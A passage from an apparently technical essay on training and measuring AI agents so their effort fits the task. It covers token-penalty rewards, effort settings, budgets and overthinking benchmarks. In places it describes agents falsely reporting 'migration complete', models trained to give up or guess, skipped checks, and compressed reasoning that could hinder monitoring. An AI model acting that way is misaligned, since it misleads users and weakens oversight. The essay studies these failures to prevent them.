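The agent should stop below each range and continue above it. With the small fault, either mistake would do so little harm that asking would waste the user's time. With the shared library, the agent should be almost certain before it goes ahead without permission. The stakes therefore matter as much as the agent's uncertainty in deciding whether to ask.

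How much a question delays the work depends on when the agent asks it. At the start of a job, the user is usually present and can settle several points at once, as in the London example. At midnight, the answer may not come until morning. If all work stops while the agent waits, asking loses about as much as stopping, and in the last row of the table the agent should go ahead whenever its guess has more than a one-in-six chance of being right. The agent can often do better by leaving the question for the user, working on files that don't depend on the answer, and keeping a copy of anything it changes. Anthropic's constitution encourages Claude to look for ways to keep working productively while it waits for a person.

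Too many questions also make each one less useful. The 2025 Model Spec warned that users who must confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of approving everything. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a change to the shared library is unwanted, and going ahead without asking loses 30 dollars on average. Asking costs 5 dollars if the user reads the question properly, but an average of 20 if the user approves half of all requests without reading them. An agent that asks about every small fault risks teaching the user to approve the library change without reading the question.

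An agent also shouldn't ask questions the user has already answered. If the user asked it to convert all 400 files and 90 remain, it should convert them, because pausing to ask whether to continue is a way of stopping early. If it has converted every file and is considering some tidying, it can finish and mention the idea in its report. The user can still ask for the tidying, but no work waits for an answer, so very little is lost if the agent was wrong to stop.

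When an agent runs out of budget or can't find a way forward, the most useful thing it can do is report accurately what it has left undone. For example, an agent moving a program off an old library might report "310 of 400 files converted" and list the other 90, so the user can start another run the same day. If it reported "migration complete" instead, the user might not find out about the remaining files until the old library was gone and the program stopped working.

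## Training models to spend effort in proportion

A model that stopped at the right point by itself would need fewer limits in the harness and fewer rules in the prompt. Developers can try to train this habit with reinforcement learning. If training rewards only correct answers, regardless of how many tokens the model uses, it encourages any step that helps even one time in a thousand. The simplest remedy is to lower the reward as the model uses more tokens.

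### A price on every token

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and every thousand tokens costs λ:

reward = correct − λt

where t is the number of tokens in thousands. If S(t) is the chance of a right answer after t thousand tokens, the average reward is S(t) − λt. With diminishing returns, it is highest where

S′(t) = λ

A fully trained model should therefore stop when one more token would improve its chance of success by less than the penalty for using that token. The same condition applies to anytime programs, but here nobody draws up a performance profile, so the model has to learn from its scored attempts which tasks benefit from more thought.

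Take an easy task with S(t) = 0.98(1 − exp(−t)) and a hard one with S(t) = 0.4(1 − exp(−t/8)). The best lengths are ln(0.98/λ) for the easy task and 8 ln(0.05/λ) for the hard one, or zero if the formula gives a negative number:

| Price per thousand tokens | Easy task: tokens | Easy task: success | Hard task: tokens | Hard task: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4,600 | 97% | 12,900 | 32% |
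| 0.03 | 3,500 | 95% | 4,100 | 16% |
| 0.05 | 3,000 | 93% | 0 | 0% |

Raising the penalty per thousand tokens from 0.03 to 0.05 barely affects the easy task but makes the model give up on the hard one. The first thousand tokens on the hard task raise the chance of success by slightly less than 0.05, so they no longer justify the penalty. A developer who looked only at easy tasks would see just a small, welcome drop in token use.

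### Whether giving up is a fault

With a penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens, giving up on the hard task maximizes the reward the developer set, but the penalty may be wrong. If a thousand tokens cost one cent, a penalty of 0.05 implies that a right answer is worth 20 cents. For a user who would pay 5 dollars, the penalty should be 0.002, at which the model should spend about 25,800 tokens on the hard task and succeed 38 percent of the time. Right answers to hard questions are often worth more than right answers to easy ones, so a single penalty for all tasks will tend to make a model give up too soon on the tasks where success matters most.

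Even when the penalty on effort is set correctly, a model that gives up should say so. The reward above gives 0 for "I couldn't solve this", while a guess has a small chance of earning 1, so it trains the model to guess.

Giving up during training is a bigger problem, because the model's chance of success is still changing. A model that stops trying a kind of problem never produces the long, successful attempts that would teach it to solve such problems. Suppose a task has no chance of success before 5,000 tokens and a 60 percent chance from then on. If success earns a reward of 1 and the penalty is 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, a 5,000-token attempt earns 0.35 on average, although nearly all of its tokens seem useless when judged individually. Reinforcement learning scores whole attempts, so the model can learn that long attempts are worthwhile, but only if it still makes some. A developer might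 therefore start training with a low penalty, even if users will later want the model to use few tokens.

### Length targets and effort labels

*L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) put a length target in each prompt and rewarded the model both for answering correctly and for meeting the target. Users could then trade accuracy against length smoothly, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model beat the much larger GPT-4o when both reasoned at the same length.

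The Korean company Naver used the same method in a released model. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), Naver replaced L1's random targets of 100 to 4,000 tokens with five fixed targets from 1,024 to 16,384. About 300 training steps taught the model to hit the target, and about 100 more taught it to finish below the target when it could. The second stage matters for proportionate effort because a model that always hits its target will pad an easy answer, though the user still has to guess how much thinking a question needs.

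OpenAI's open gpt-oss models take an effort setting of "low", "medium" or "high" in the system prompt instead of a number. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained them. Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, suspects that OpenAI trained the models to imitate example answers of suitable length for each label and also used reinforcement learning with a heavier length penalty at lower levels.

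The effort labels work roughly as a user would want. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested the smaller gpt-oss model on 160 problems and found that high effort raised accuracy from 82.5 to 86.3 percent overall, but from 53.8 to 69.2 percent on the third that people found hardest. The shorter traces at low effort could mean that the model reasons more efficiently, or only that it stops sooner. To find out which, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) compare runs of the same question at equal lengths.

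### Interrupted thinking

Alibaba trained Qwen3 to switch its reasoning on and off by using examples with and without reasoning traces. Users can also set a limit on the reasoning. When the model reaches it, the program interrupts the reasoning and inserts an instruction to answer. Raschka notes that Qwen3's developers never trained it to answer from partial reasoning. The ability emerged after the model had learned to answer both with and without reasoning.

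Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra to handle interruptions by cutting reasoning traces at random lengths while keeping the answers that the full traces had reached. This probably helps the model produce a usable answer when time runs out, but it may also teach the model to give answers its shortened reasoning doesn't support. Either way, the model learns to cope with being stopped at a point someone else chooses.

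### Specialists and budgets for each problem

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate specialist for each of three reasoning modes, each with its own length penalty and text limit. The mode with the most thinking got the mildest penalty and the highest limit. DeepSeek then combined the specialists through on-policy distillation, in which a single model writes its own responses and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists assign to each token. *ORBIT* (2026) uses a similar method and reports that its modes are clearly separated and that each stays accurate.

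Training a separate specialist for each effort mode prevents a penalty meant for low effort from teaching the high-effort specialist to give up. Separate training alone doesn't make any specialist put more effort into hard problems than easy ones.

Moonshot AI addresses this in its Kimi models by setting a token budget for each problem. Raschka explains that for Kimi K2.5, the developers set the budget at a chosen percentile of the lengths of the model's correct answers to that problem. They applied the budget only once the model solved the problem reliably, and they alternated between training with and without budgets so that the model could still learn from long solutions. When they tested the method on an earlier model, it reduced token use by 25 to 30 percent with little change in scores. The savings carried over from mathematics and programming to science and general questions.

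*Kimi K3* (2026) extends reinforcement learning to several effort levels. The developers trained nine specialists, one for each combination of three effort levels and three domains, and distilled them into one model. On simple tasks with checkable answers, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and any response over the budget scores −1.

This makes running over budget worse than being wrong. Suppose the model is near its budget with an answer that is 50 percent likely to be right. More thinking would raise that to 80 percent, but there is a 30 percent chance of running over. Stopping gives an average reward of 0.50, and continuing gives 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3, or 0.26. Well below the budget, however, using more tokens doesn't reduce the reward. The model therefore learns to stay within a limit, and how proportionate its effort is depends on the limits its developers chose.

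genaiassembling, in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, notes that K3 scored 91.2 percent on BrowseComp, a test of web research, at half the cost of GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences in size and pricing also affect that comparison, so it reveals little about the budgets themselves.

### A continuous price

The reward used to train Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines, comes closest to the simple one described at the start. During training, the system message gave an effort value between 0 and 1, and the developers adjusted the penalty per token to match. On Terminal-Bench, Inkling matched Nemotron 3 Ultra with a third of the tokens. The company hasn't published the exact formula, and its guide *Thinking effort* warns that a higher value doesn't guarantee a longer or more accurate response.

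*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) does give a formula. The effort level b runs from 1 to 100, and the price falls exponentially as it rises:

k(b) = k₀ exp(−(b − b_min)/τ)

Here k₀ is the price at the lowest training level, b_min, and τ controls how fast the price falls. DeepSeek derives the same stopping condition, S′(t) = price, and assumes that the benefit of further thinking also fades exponentially. Each equal step in effort should then add the same number of tokens to a given task. In the example above, cutting the price to 37 percent (1/e) of its previous level adds 1,000 tokens to the easy task and 8,000 to the hard one, provided the model was already working on both.

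The measured lengths fit this pattern loosely. Between effort levels 25 and 100, the average response grew from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens on AIME 2026 and from 29,100 to 86,100 on MathArena Apex, a much harder set of competition problems. Accuracy on Apex rose from 25.3 to 65.6 percent. But length at least doubled on all eight reasoning benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, where accuracy rose by only 1.3 points. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* similarly found that the effort setting acts more like a fixed multiplier than a budget adjusted to the task. With coding agents, higher effort always lengthened the runs, but success was only loosely related to effort and sometimes fell slightly as effort increased.

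DeepSeek also caps the total deduction, which changes what happens on hard tasks. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 per 1,000 tokens and the cap is 0.3, reached at 6,000 tokens. The model should still stop at about 3,000 tokens on the easy task. On the hard task, using 32,000 tokens now scores 0.39 − 0.30, or 0.09, which beats giving up. But because tokens past 6,000 add no further penalty, the model has no reason to stop after that point. DeepSeek acknowledges that its derivation doesn't cover the range where the cap applies. A developer who uses a cap therefore still needs a separate limit on length.

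### When every attempt is right

GRPO, the algorithm behind many of these recipes, compares several attempts at the same problem. It usually subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt is right, their rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even tiny differences.

If a group contains four right answers of 3,000, 3,100, 3,200 and 3,300 tokens, the shortest scores about +1.3 and the longest about −1.3 after division by the group's standard deviation. In a group with two right answers and two wrong ones, the right answers score about +1 and the wrong ones about −1. Training therefore pushes harder to save 300 tokens than to get the answer right. Lowering the penalty per token doesn't help, because the division cancels it out when every answer in the group is right.

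The same arithmetic can train away useful checks. Suppose a check uses 500 tokens and raises the chance of a right answer from 95 to 100 percent. With a penalty of 0.03 per 1,000 tokens, the check reduces the reward by 0.015 but adds 0.05 on average, so the model should keep it. Now suppose four of the eight attempts in a group use the check. All eight are right 81 percent of the time, and each checked attempt then scores −1. When one unchecked attempt is wrong, which happens 17 percent of the time, each checked attempt scores only about +0.36. On average the checked attempts score about −0.7, so training discourages the check even though its expected gain is more than three times its penalty. If the developer subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, training favors the check.

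Some penalties directly target checking. *Correct, Concise and Complete* penalizes tokens written after the first correct answer. This shortened Qwen3-8B's responses by 28 percent and lowered its accuracy by 1.6 points. Qwen3-32B's responses shrank by 40 percent and its accuracy fell by 2.5 points. The training program has the correct answer to compare against, but the model doesn't, so the model may learn to stop after its first answer, right or wrong. When a mistake would do the user little harm, shorter responses may be worth the lost accuracy.

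### Side effects of rewarding brevity

A model can also save tokens by writing less clearly. Thinking Machines observed that Inkling's reasoning dropped grammatical words during training, although the reward did not specifically target this. The company says the reasoning remained understandable and the final answers were unaffected. It also says that Cognition, another AI company, had noticed a similar change. If the compression continues, people who use the reasoning to check an answer or watch for misbehavior could lose a useful source of evidence. Developers could guard against this by testing whether a reader who sees only the reasoning can still find planted mistakes.

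DeepSeek's formula counts only reasoning tokens, so a model could lower its count by moving some of its working into the answer. Counting the whole response would prevent this but would also discourage thorough reports.

Training systems can favor short responses by accident. When a system generates many responses at once, the short ones finish first and can fill the early training batches. DeepSeek discards some of these early responses so that the model doesn't overfit to overly short ones.

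*The Art of Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) warns of a "short-is-correct trap" and reports that a length bias learned in training carried over to other subjects and levels of difficulty. This transfer helps when a model has learned to stop rechecking simple sums. It also makes it more plausible that penalties on short tasks contribute to agents quitting long ones, though the experiments with Qwen3 models don't test that directly.

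### Penalties that depend on difficulty

Setting a budget for each problem seems an obvious improvement on using one limit for all. *The Halt Vector* (2026) tested the idea on 3,000 problems with eight stored attempts each. With a single limit, about 52 percent of the problems gave no useful training signal, because the limit was far too loose for some and far too tight for others. Setting each problem's budget at the 30th percentile of the lengths of its correct attempts reduced that share to about 1 percent.

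Actual training gave a different result. On AMC, a set of competition problems, the best version with individual budgets shortened reasoning by 4.5 percent, and the version trained on all the data shortened it by 0.3 percent. A simple global penalty beat every version with individual budgets. All the savings were small, so this is weak evidence for global penalties, but it shows that a better signal on stored answers doesn't guarantee better training.

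The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a recommendation model, describes a penalty on reasoning tokens above a budget. The budget is based on the shorter acceptable reasoning traces for the same request. Shortening a trace that is already within budget brings no further reward, which reduces the incentive to delete necessary evidence. The penalty does not apply when a request has too few acceptable traces to compare. Because the budget depends on the model's current traces, it can fall as they get shorter, so the method also sets a minimum budget.

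*More* (2026) penalizes answers that are too short as well as those that are too long. Each combination of difficulty and reasoning mode has a range of acceptable lengths, and the penalty grows with the relative distance outside it. If the range is 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, right answers of 1,000 and 6,000 tokens get the same penalty, because the first is 50% below the minimum and the second is 50% above the maximum. For wrong answers, the penalty for being too short is only a tenth as large.

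That weighting is odd if the aim is to prevent premature stopping. A right answer in 1,000 tokens suggests that the range was too high, and penalizing it rewards padding. More work might have helped if the answer was wrong, but in that case the length penalty adds little pressure to continue beyond the loss of the accuracy reward.

Another approach is to have tasks share one token budget. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026), a model works through several problems in order under a strict token limit, and its reward is the share it gets right. Unnecessary reasoning then lowers the reward only if it leaves too few tokens to solve another problem. If the easy and hard tasks from the earlier example share 8,000 tokens, the best split is about 3,500 for the easy task and 4,500 for the hard one, which corresponds to a penalty of just under 0.03 per thousand tokens. The developer chooses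 the budget instead of the penalty. If the budget is less than about 3,000 tokens, the hard task should again get none.

### Training search agents when to stop

Through reinforcement learning, Search-R1 learned to search but not to stop when the evidence warranted it. Newer experiments factor the number of searches into the reward. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) rewards a right answer in proportion to the budget it leaves unused, and also scores it against other right answers to the same question. In that comparison, three right answers that took two, four and six searches would earn about 1, 0.5 and 0.

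The weight on this search reward is proportional to the share of attempts that succeed. If two of eight attempts succeed, the weight is a quarter of its maximum, so training mainly rewards getting the answer right. If all eight succeed, the search reward dominates. This reduces the pressure to search less on hard questions, but the model may still skip checks on questions it usually gets right.

An agent that answers wrongly earns no search reward, whether it searched twice or eight times. The search reward therefore doesn't train agents to abandon a broken tool unless stopping sooner helps them answer correctly from memory.

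*CARE-PO* (2026) estimates how many tool calls each training task needs and measures the agent's tool use relative to that number. One extra call counts as a third more on a task that needs three calls, but only a tenth more on a task that needs ten. The method also penalizes repeated calls, to discourage pointless persistence, and missing evidence, to discourage stopping too soon. Users can choose a low or high effort tier, which changes how much the agent gains by saving calls and loses by making too many.

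Repeating a call is sometimes sensible, such as when a search service is briefly unavailable. The experiments with broken tools showed how much an agent can lose by quitting just before a tool recovers. To teach an agent when to retry, training would need to include tools that fail for varying lengths of time, some permanently.

### A proposal for training on stated tolerances

These recipes teach a model to follow a length, a budget or an effort level. None of them teaches it what to do differently when a user asks for "within two points" instead of "within five". Developers have tried several of the parts such training would need, but the combination remains a proposal:

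| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| A price that changes with the requested effort | Tried in Inkling and in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |
| Cost relative to the work a task needs | Tried in *CARE-PO* |
| Penalties for too much and too little | Tried for length in *More*, and for tool use in *CARE-PO* |
| Rewards that make answering worthwhile only above some confidence | Tried in Inkling |
| A numerical tolerance in the prompt, with a reward based on the work it requires | Proposal |

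Inkling's training on factual questions comes closest to using a stated tolerance for error. Answering raised the model's expected reward only when it was likely to be right, so otherwise its best policy was to say that it didn't know or give a hedged guess. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses w. The model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds w/(1 + w), which is 80 percent for a penalty of 4 and 95 percent for a penalty of 19. A developer could vary w and state the resulting threshold in the prompt. Adding a penalty for each token would also teach the model how long to work towards that threshold and when to report that it can't reach it.

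To extend this to other work, developers could start with tasks where they know how much work is enough. They could generate files of records with a known share of faults, ask the model to estimate that share, and vary the margin of error allowed from task to task. If 10 percent of the records are faulty, estimating the share to within two percentage points at 95 percent confidence requires a random sample of about 865 records, compared with about 3,460 for one point and about 140 for five. For a migration, they could plant a known number of files that need changing and others that only look as if they do. For a search, they could decide in advance whether the search tool will recover after it fails.

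The reward should depend on the work as well as the result, because an agent that stops too early can still get the right answer by luck. An agent that checks only 100 records from the file above has about a 60 percent chance of landing within two points, so a program that scored only the answer would often reward it. The program could instead penalize the agent for stopping before the required sample and, separately, for every record it checks beyond that. The penalty for extra records shouldn't have a cap, since an agent past the cap would have no reason to stop.

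A fixed price per record and a fixed penalty for errors can't replace the stated tolerance, because the right penalty depends on the share of records that are faulty. Suppose each record costs one cent to check. When 10 percent are faulty, a penalty of about 75 dollars for missing by more than two points makes 865 records the best sample. When half are faulty, the tolerance requires 2,401 records, and the penalty would have to be about 210 dollars to make that the best choice. Training with the smaller penalty would teach the agent to check too few records to meet the tolerance on the half-faulty file. Training with the larger one would teach it to check about 1,240 records on the other file, which needs only 865.

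The penalty on effort should still vary during training, so that the agent learns when it matters. If the user has set a firm tolerance, a higher penalty should make the agent avoid extra work, or say early on that the request will take more effort than the budget allows. It shouldn't make the agent stop short of the tolerance and claim to have met it. If the user asks only for "a good estimate", the agent should adjust its effort to the penalty. Training would therefore need both kinds of request, with full credit for an honest partial report when the budget is too small.

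The main objection to this training is that if developers can calculate how much work a task requires, they can usually enforce that amount with a few lines of code in the harness. The training is worthwhile only if the habit carries over to tasks where nobody can calculate the amount, such as finding the cause of an unfamiliar fault. Length biases do carry over between subjects, which is some evidence that this habit might too, but a model could also learn only the sample-size formula. A fairly inexpensive test would be to train a small model on sampling and migration tasks, then ask it to investigate faults whose causes the developers planted.

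## Measuring whether effort is proportionate

Developers usually describe an agent by the share of tasks it solves and the average number of tokens it uses per task, but these averages don't show whether it divides its tokens well between easy and hard tasks. Suppose half the tasks in a test are easy and half are hard, and two agents each solve 95 percent of the easy ones and 45 percent of the hard ones, using an average of 5,000 tokens per task. One uses 1,000 tokens on each easy task and 9,000 on each hard one. The other, built on a stronger model, uses 5,000 on every task, even though it has finished each easy one after 1,000. With 9,000 tokens per hard task, it would solve 60 percent of them. Moving the 4,000 surplus tokens from each easy task to a hard one would therefore raise its overall score from 70 to 77.5 percent without increasing its average token use.

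### Work done and work needed

The most direct measure of effort calibration is the work an agent did divided by the work the task needed. Overshoot is the amount by which this ratio exceeds 1, and undershoot is the amount by which it falls short of 1. Suppose three agents estimate the share of faulty records in the million-record file. The user wants a margin of two points, and half the records are faulty, so each agent needs to read 2,401:

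| Records read | Ratio | Result | Margin of error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1.04 | Overshoot of 0.04 | 1.96 points | $25 |
| 24,000 | 10.0 | Overshoot of 9.0 | 0.63 points | $240 |
| 300 | 0.12 | Undershoot of 0.88 | 5.7 points | $3 |

Reading 2,500 records is close to ideal, since an agent that works in batches will usually go slightly over. Reading only 300 gives a margin of error nearly three times as wide as the user allowed. A developer should report overshoot and undershoot separately, because an agent that does ten times the work needed on one task and an eighth of it on the next can look fine on average.

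It is often hard to know how much work a task needs. If only 10 percent of the records are faulty, checking 865 is enough, and an agent that tracks its margin of error and stops at 875 has done well. A developer who compared 875 with the worst-case figure of 2,401 would wrongly conclude that the agent had stopped far too early. The fairest comparison is with a good stopping rule that uses the same information the agent has.

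For reasoning models, Caldarella and colleagues define the work needed as the shortest part of the trace from which the model gives the right answer. By this measure, R1-VL needed an average of 25 steps for a set of visual mathematics problems but wrote 45. If the model never reaches the right answer, they count the full length as needed. This is reasonable for calculating an average, but it means that a model working in vain on an impossible problem gets a ratio of 1 between steps written and steps needed.

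The ratio also leaves out what the work costs. Ten times too much effort wastes 216 dollars on the records but perhaps a fraction of a cent on a trivial question.

### Stopping regret

Stopping regret is the value an agent loses by not stopping at the best point. If U(t) is the value of the result after t units of work, minus the cost of that work, and the agent stops at T, then

regret = max U(t) − U(T)

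Suppose a contract pays a fixed fee for any estimate that meets the two-point tolerance and nothing otherwise. An agent does best by reading 2,401 records, and its regret is how much less it earns than that. The agent that read 24,000 has a regret of 216 dollars, whatever the fee. The agent that read 300 loses the fee but saves 21 dollars on checks, so its regret is 79 dollars if the fee is 100 dollars and 479 if the fee is 500. Stopping too soon is the worse error once the fee exceeds about 237 dollars. Regret puts both errors on one scale, but the developer has to know what the result is worth to calculate it.

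In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured something close to overshoot and regret for six open models. They cut each reasoning trace about every 256 tokens, had the model answer 16 times from each cut, and found the earliest cut with the highest accuracy. On average, 64.3 percent of the tokens came after that cut, and accuracy at the end of the trace was 9 points lower than at the cut.

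The two measures can differ a lot. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, 79 percent of the tokens came after the best point, but the model lost only 1.8 points of accuracy. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the figures were 61 percent and 17 points. A developer would start with the mathematics problems to save money, or with the science questions to get better answers.

Part of the loss in accuracy may come from choosing the best point in hindsight. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50 percent at every one of 33 cuts. With 16 answers per cut, the best cut will score about 75 percent on average, by luck alone. The model would seem to lose 25 points by continuing, even though its true accuracy stayed the same. If its true accuracy were 98 percent, the apparent loss could be at most about 2 points. This could help explain why the measured loss was so much larger on GPQA than on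 MATH500, though longer reasoning may also do more harm on science questions. Researchers can avoid this bias by using half of the answers to choose the stopping point and the other half to measure accuracy there.

Guan and colleagues also calculated the best results that three kinds of stopping rule could achieve with perfect hindsight. Full reasoning was right 72 percent of the time:

| What the rule can choose | Highest accuracy | Share of the full token budget needed to match full reasoning |
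|---|---|---|
| No reasoning or full reasoning, for each question | 73% | 71% |
| A token limit for each question | 76% | 35% |
| A stopping point for each attempt | 81% | 14% |

The last row gives the most favorable result because the rule can take advantage of lucky moments in individual attempts. Between two attempts by the same model at the same question, the share of tokens after the best point differed by 20 percentage points on average. For each kind of rule, a published example fell short of the limit. No real rule could reach these limits, so flaws in the published rules explain only part of the shortfall.

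### Finished work that falls short

For tasks with a clear standard, a developer can count how often an agent reports that it has finished when its result doesn't meet the standard. This rate of stopping below the standard is easy to understand and catches the error users are least likely to notice. It doesn't show how far short the work fell, and an agent can reduce it by always using its whole budget, so a developer should report it next to overshoot. The developer should count reports of partial work, such as "310 of 400 files converted", separately because the agent hasn't claimed to be finished.

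The measured rate of premature stops also depends on the verifier. Liu and colleagues found that most of the defects in their tests for repaired and rebuilt software made correct work fail. Suppose an agent really stops too soon in 5 percent of runs, and the verifier rejects 10 percent of good work. The measured rate is then 14.5 percent, and about two thirds of the apparent premature stops are good work that the verifier wrongly rejected.

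### Cost per correct solution

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the average cost of an attempt, C, by the probability that it succeeds, R:

cost per correct solution = C/R

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability R, an agent needs 1/R attempts on average to get one right answer. At 1 dollar per attempt and a 60 percent success rate, a right answer costs an average of 1.67 dollars. At 4 dollars per attempt and an 80 percent success rate, it costs 5 dollars.

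If no attempt ever succeeds, the cost of a right answer is infinite. Erol and colleagues therefore also calculate the cheapest way to get a right answer from any available model or a human expert, which is always finite. They calculate this cost for each problem separately and then average, because pooling the problems can be misleading. If a model solves half its problems 50 percent of the time and the rest never, at 1 dollar per attempt, the pooled figure is 4 dollars, even though a right answer from that model costs 2 dollars on half the problems and is unobtainable on the rest.

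Cost per correct solution can make an agent that stops too soon look excellent. When half the records are faulty, an agent that estimates the faulty share from 300 records gets within two percentage points about 55 percent of the time. If those estimates count as correct, each one costs 5.50 dollars, while a correct estimate from 2,500 records costs about 26 dollars. But the 300-record estimates are of little use to the user, who can't tell which ones are correct. The measure works best when a reliable test identifies right answers and the agent can try again after a wrong one.

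### Accuracy-cost frontiers

A developer can also plot each agent's accuracy against its cost. An agent is on the frontier if no other agent is both cheaper and more accurate. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, argued for reporting agents this way because developers can often raise accuracy by paying for more attempts. On 164 short programming problems, they compared three elaborate agents with simple alternatives, such as retrying up to five times with gradually more random outputs. Over five runs of each agent, none of the elaborate ones was significantly more accurate than retrying this way, and one cost over 50 times as much. They measured cost in dollars because buyers pay in dollars and substitutes such as model size can mislead.

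Each point on such a plot is an average over tasks, so it can't show which tasks received the effort. But a frontier can provide a baseline. If low effort costs 1 dollar and solves 60 percent of tasks, and high effort costs 4 dollars and solves 80 percent, then choosing between them by coin toss costs 2.50 dollars and solves 70 percent on average. An agent that chooses its own effort level and spends 2.50 dollars on average has to solve more than 70 percent to show that it puts more effort into the tasks that benefit from it. The models that picked their own levels in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* did not consistently pass this kind of test.

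### Effort on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, October 2025) reports results from 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks. It compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 with no reasoning and with high reasoning, and OpenAI's o4-mini at low and high effort. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more effort gave equal or lower accuracy.

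The leaderboard's result is weak evidence that effort hurts, though people often cite it for that. If effort made no difference, chance would produce 21 or more results against the higher level about one time in five, and more often if ties are common. For the Claude models, "high" meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning. Newer models have gained much more from effort on hard tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, nearly doubled its score on the simulated delivery company. The leaderboard's result does show that developers can't assume more effort will help.

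The leaderboard's data also contained errors. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that the leaderboard had counted some model calls twice. Reported usage was exactly double the true figure in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One run of Claude Opus 4.1 that cost 75 dollars was listed at 150. Because the errors affected some runs more than others, they changed which agents looked like good value.

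Another error affected a customer service test, where the program graded a conversation only if it ended in a recognized way. The leaderboard's general-purpose agent often sent a closing message and exited, so the program graded only 51 percent of its conversations and recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded them all, the agent's success rate on 41 tasks rose from 30 to 43 percent, matching that of an agent written for the test. Anyone reading the original scores could have blamed the general-purpose agent for stopping too soon. The maintainers confirmed the errors and added warnings in October 2026 but have not corrected the stored results. Some of the 36 effort comparisons may include affected runs.

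### Scoring both errors together

Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, combine a test of overthinking with a test of underthinking. The first has 1,460 easy questions, such as how many centimeters long a one-meter rod is. A right answer with no thinking scores 1, and the score falls steadily to zero at 1,000 thinking tokens. The second has 610 puzzles and competition problems, chosen from types where a small model that reasons beats a much larger one that doesn't. Here only accuracy counts. If A is the average score on the easy questions and B is accuracy on the hard ones, the combined score is

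F₁ = 2AB/(A + B)

which stays close to the lower of the two. The latest results the paper gives are from October 2025 and cover 33 models, most of which newer ones have since overtaken:

| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 78.6 | 65.0 | 71.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.3 | 57.9 | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning | 71.3 | 58.3 | 64.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no reasoning | 97.4 | 32.1 | 48.3 |
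| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 96.7 | 18.9 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 14.6 | 55.5 | 23.2 |

With reasoning on, Qwen3-235B answered 98 percent of the easy questions correctly but used about 1,600 tokens on each, so its score on them was close to zero.

Scoring the two errors together also shows when reducing one increases the other. Aggarwal and colleagues tested six combinations of a model and a method for shortening its reasoning, and accuracy on hard questions fell in five. Qwen3-8B trained to follow length targets used 45 percent fewer tokens on easy questions, but its accuracy on hard ones fell from 47.7 to 34.6 percent. Asking Qwen3 models not to overthink cut tokens on easy questions by 23 percent and lowered accuracy on hard ones by only about one point.

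On easy questions, a right answer earns no credit if the model uses 1,000 tokens, even though those tokens may cost the user only a cent. On hard questions, the scoring doesn't penalize tokens at all, so a model that uses ten times as many as it needs gets the same score. A wrong answer to a hard question may also come from a lack of ability rather than too little thinking. The benchmark is therefore better at finding gross overthinking than at measuring underthinking.

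### Changing one thing at a time

All these measures score an agent under only one set of conditions, so they can miss when it stops at the right point for the wrong reason. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* doubled the budget and found that the small models had been stopping because of the deadline.

A developer can make similar changes to the records task, again with half the records faulty and a budget of 50 dollars:

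| Change | What a well-calibrated agent does | Sign of poor calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Double the budget to $100 | Still stops at about 2,401 records | Reads more because it can |
| Double the price to two cents | Still reads about 2,401, which now cost $48 | Reads fewer and still claims two points |
| Tighten the tolerance to one point | Says early on that this takes 9,604 records and $96, and offers 1.4 points for $50 | Reads slightly more and claims one point |
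| Raise the stakes | Keeps to two points, and mentions what a narrower margin would cost | Reads until the money runs out |

The right responses differ when the user sets no standard and wants the best result for the money. In the earlier example of drafts whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, quadrupling the price of a draft should cut the average number of drafts from 5 to 2.5, and quadrupling the value of quality should raise it to 10. Doubling a budget the agent wasn't going to use up should still change nothing. If the stakes are higher because a wrong result would do more harm, the agent should look for a stronger check before it makes more attempts.

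An agent should use a larger budget if the original one was too small. When Liu and colleagues doubled the turns allowed to the model GLM-5.3 flash, the circuit simulator it was building passed after having failed all ten of its test circuits. A chip design tool built by the same model still produced nothing usable with twice the turns. A developer who doubles a budget should record whether the result improved as well as whether the agent used more turns.

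Some changes to a task shouldn't affect effort. Aggarwal and colleagues added irrelevant options to multiple-choice questions, and models wrote about 42 more tokens of reasoning for each added option. A developer could run a similar test by adding irrelevant files to a programming task. The developer can also compare histories of equal length, as in the time-matched contrast, to test whether an agent responds to evidence and not just to elapsed time.

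### Luck, easy tasks and waiting time

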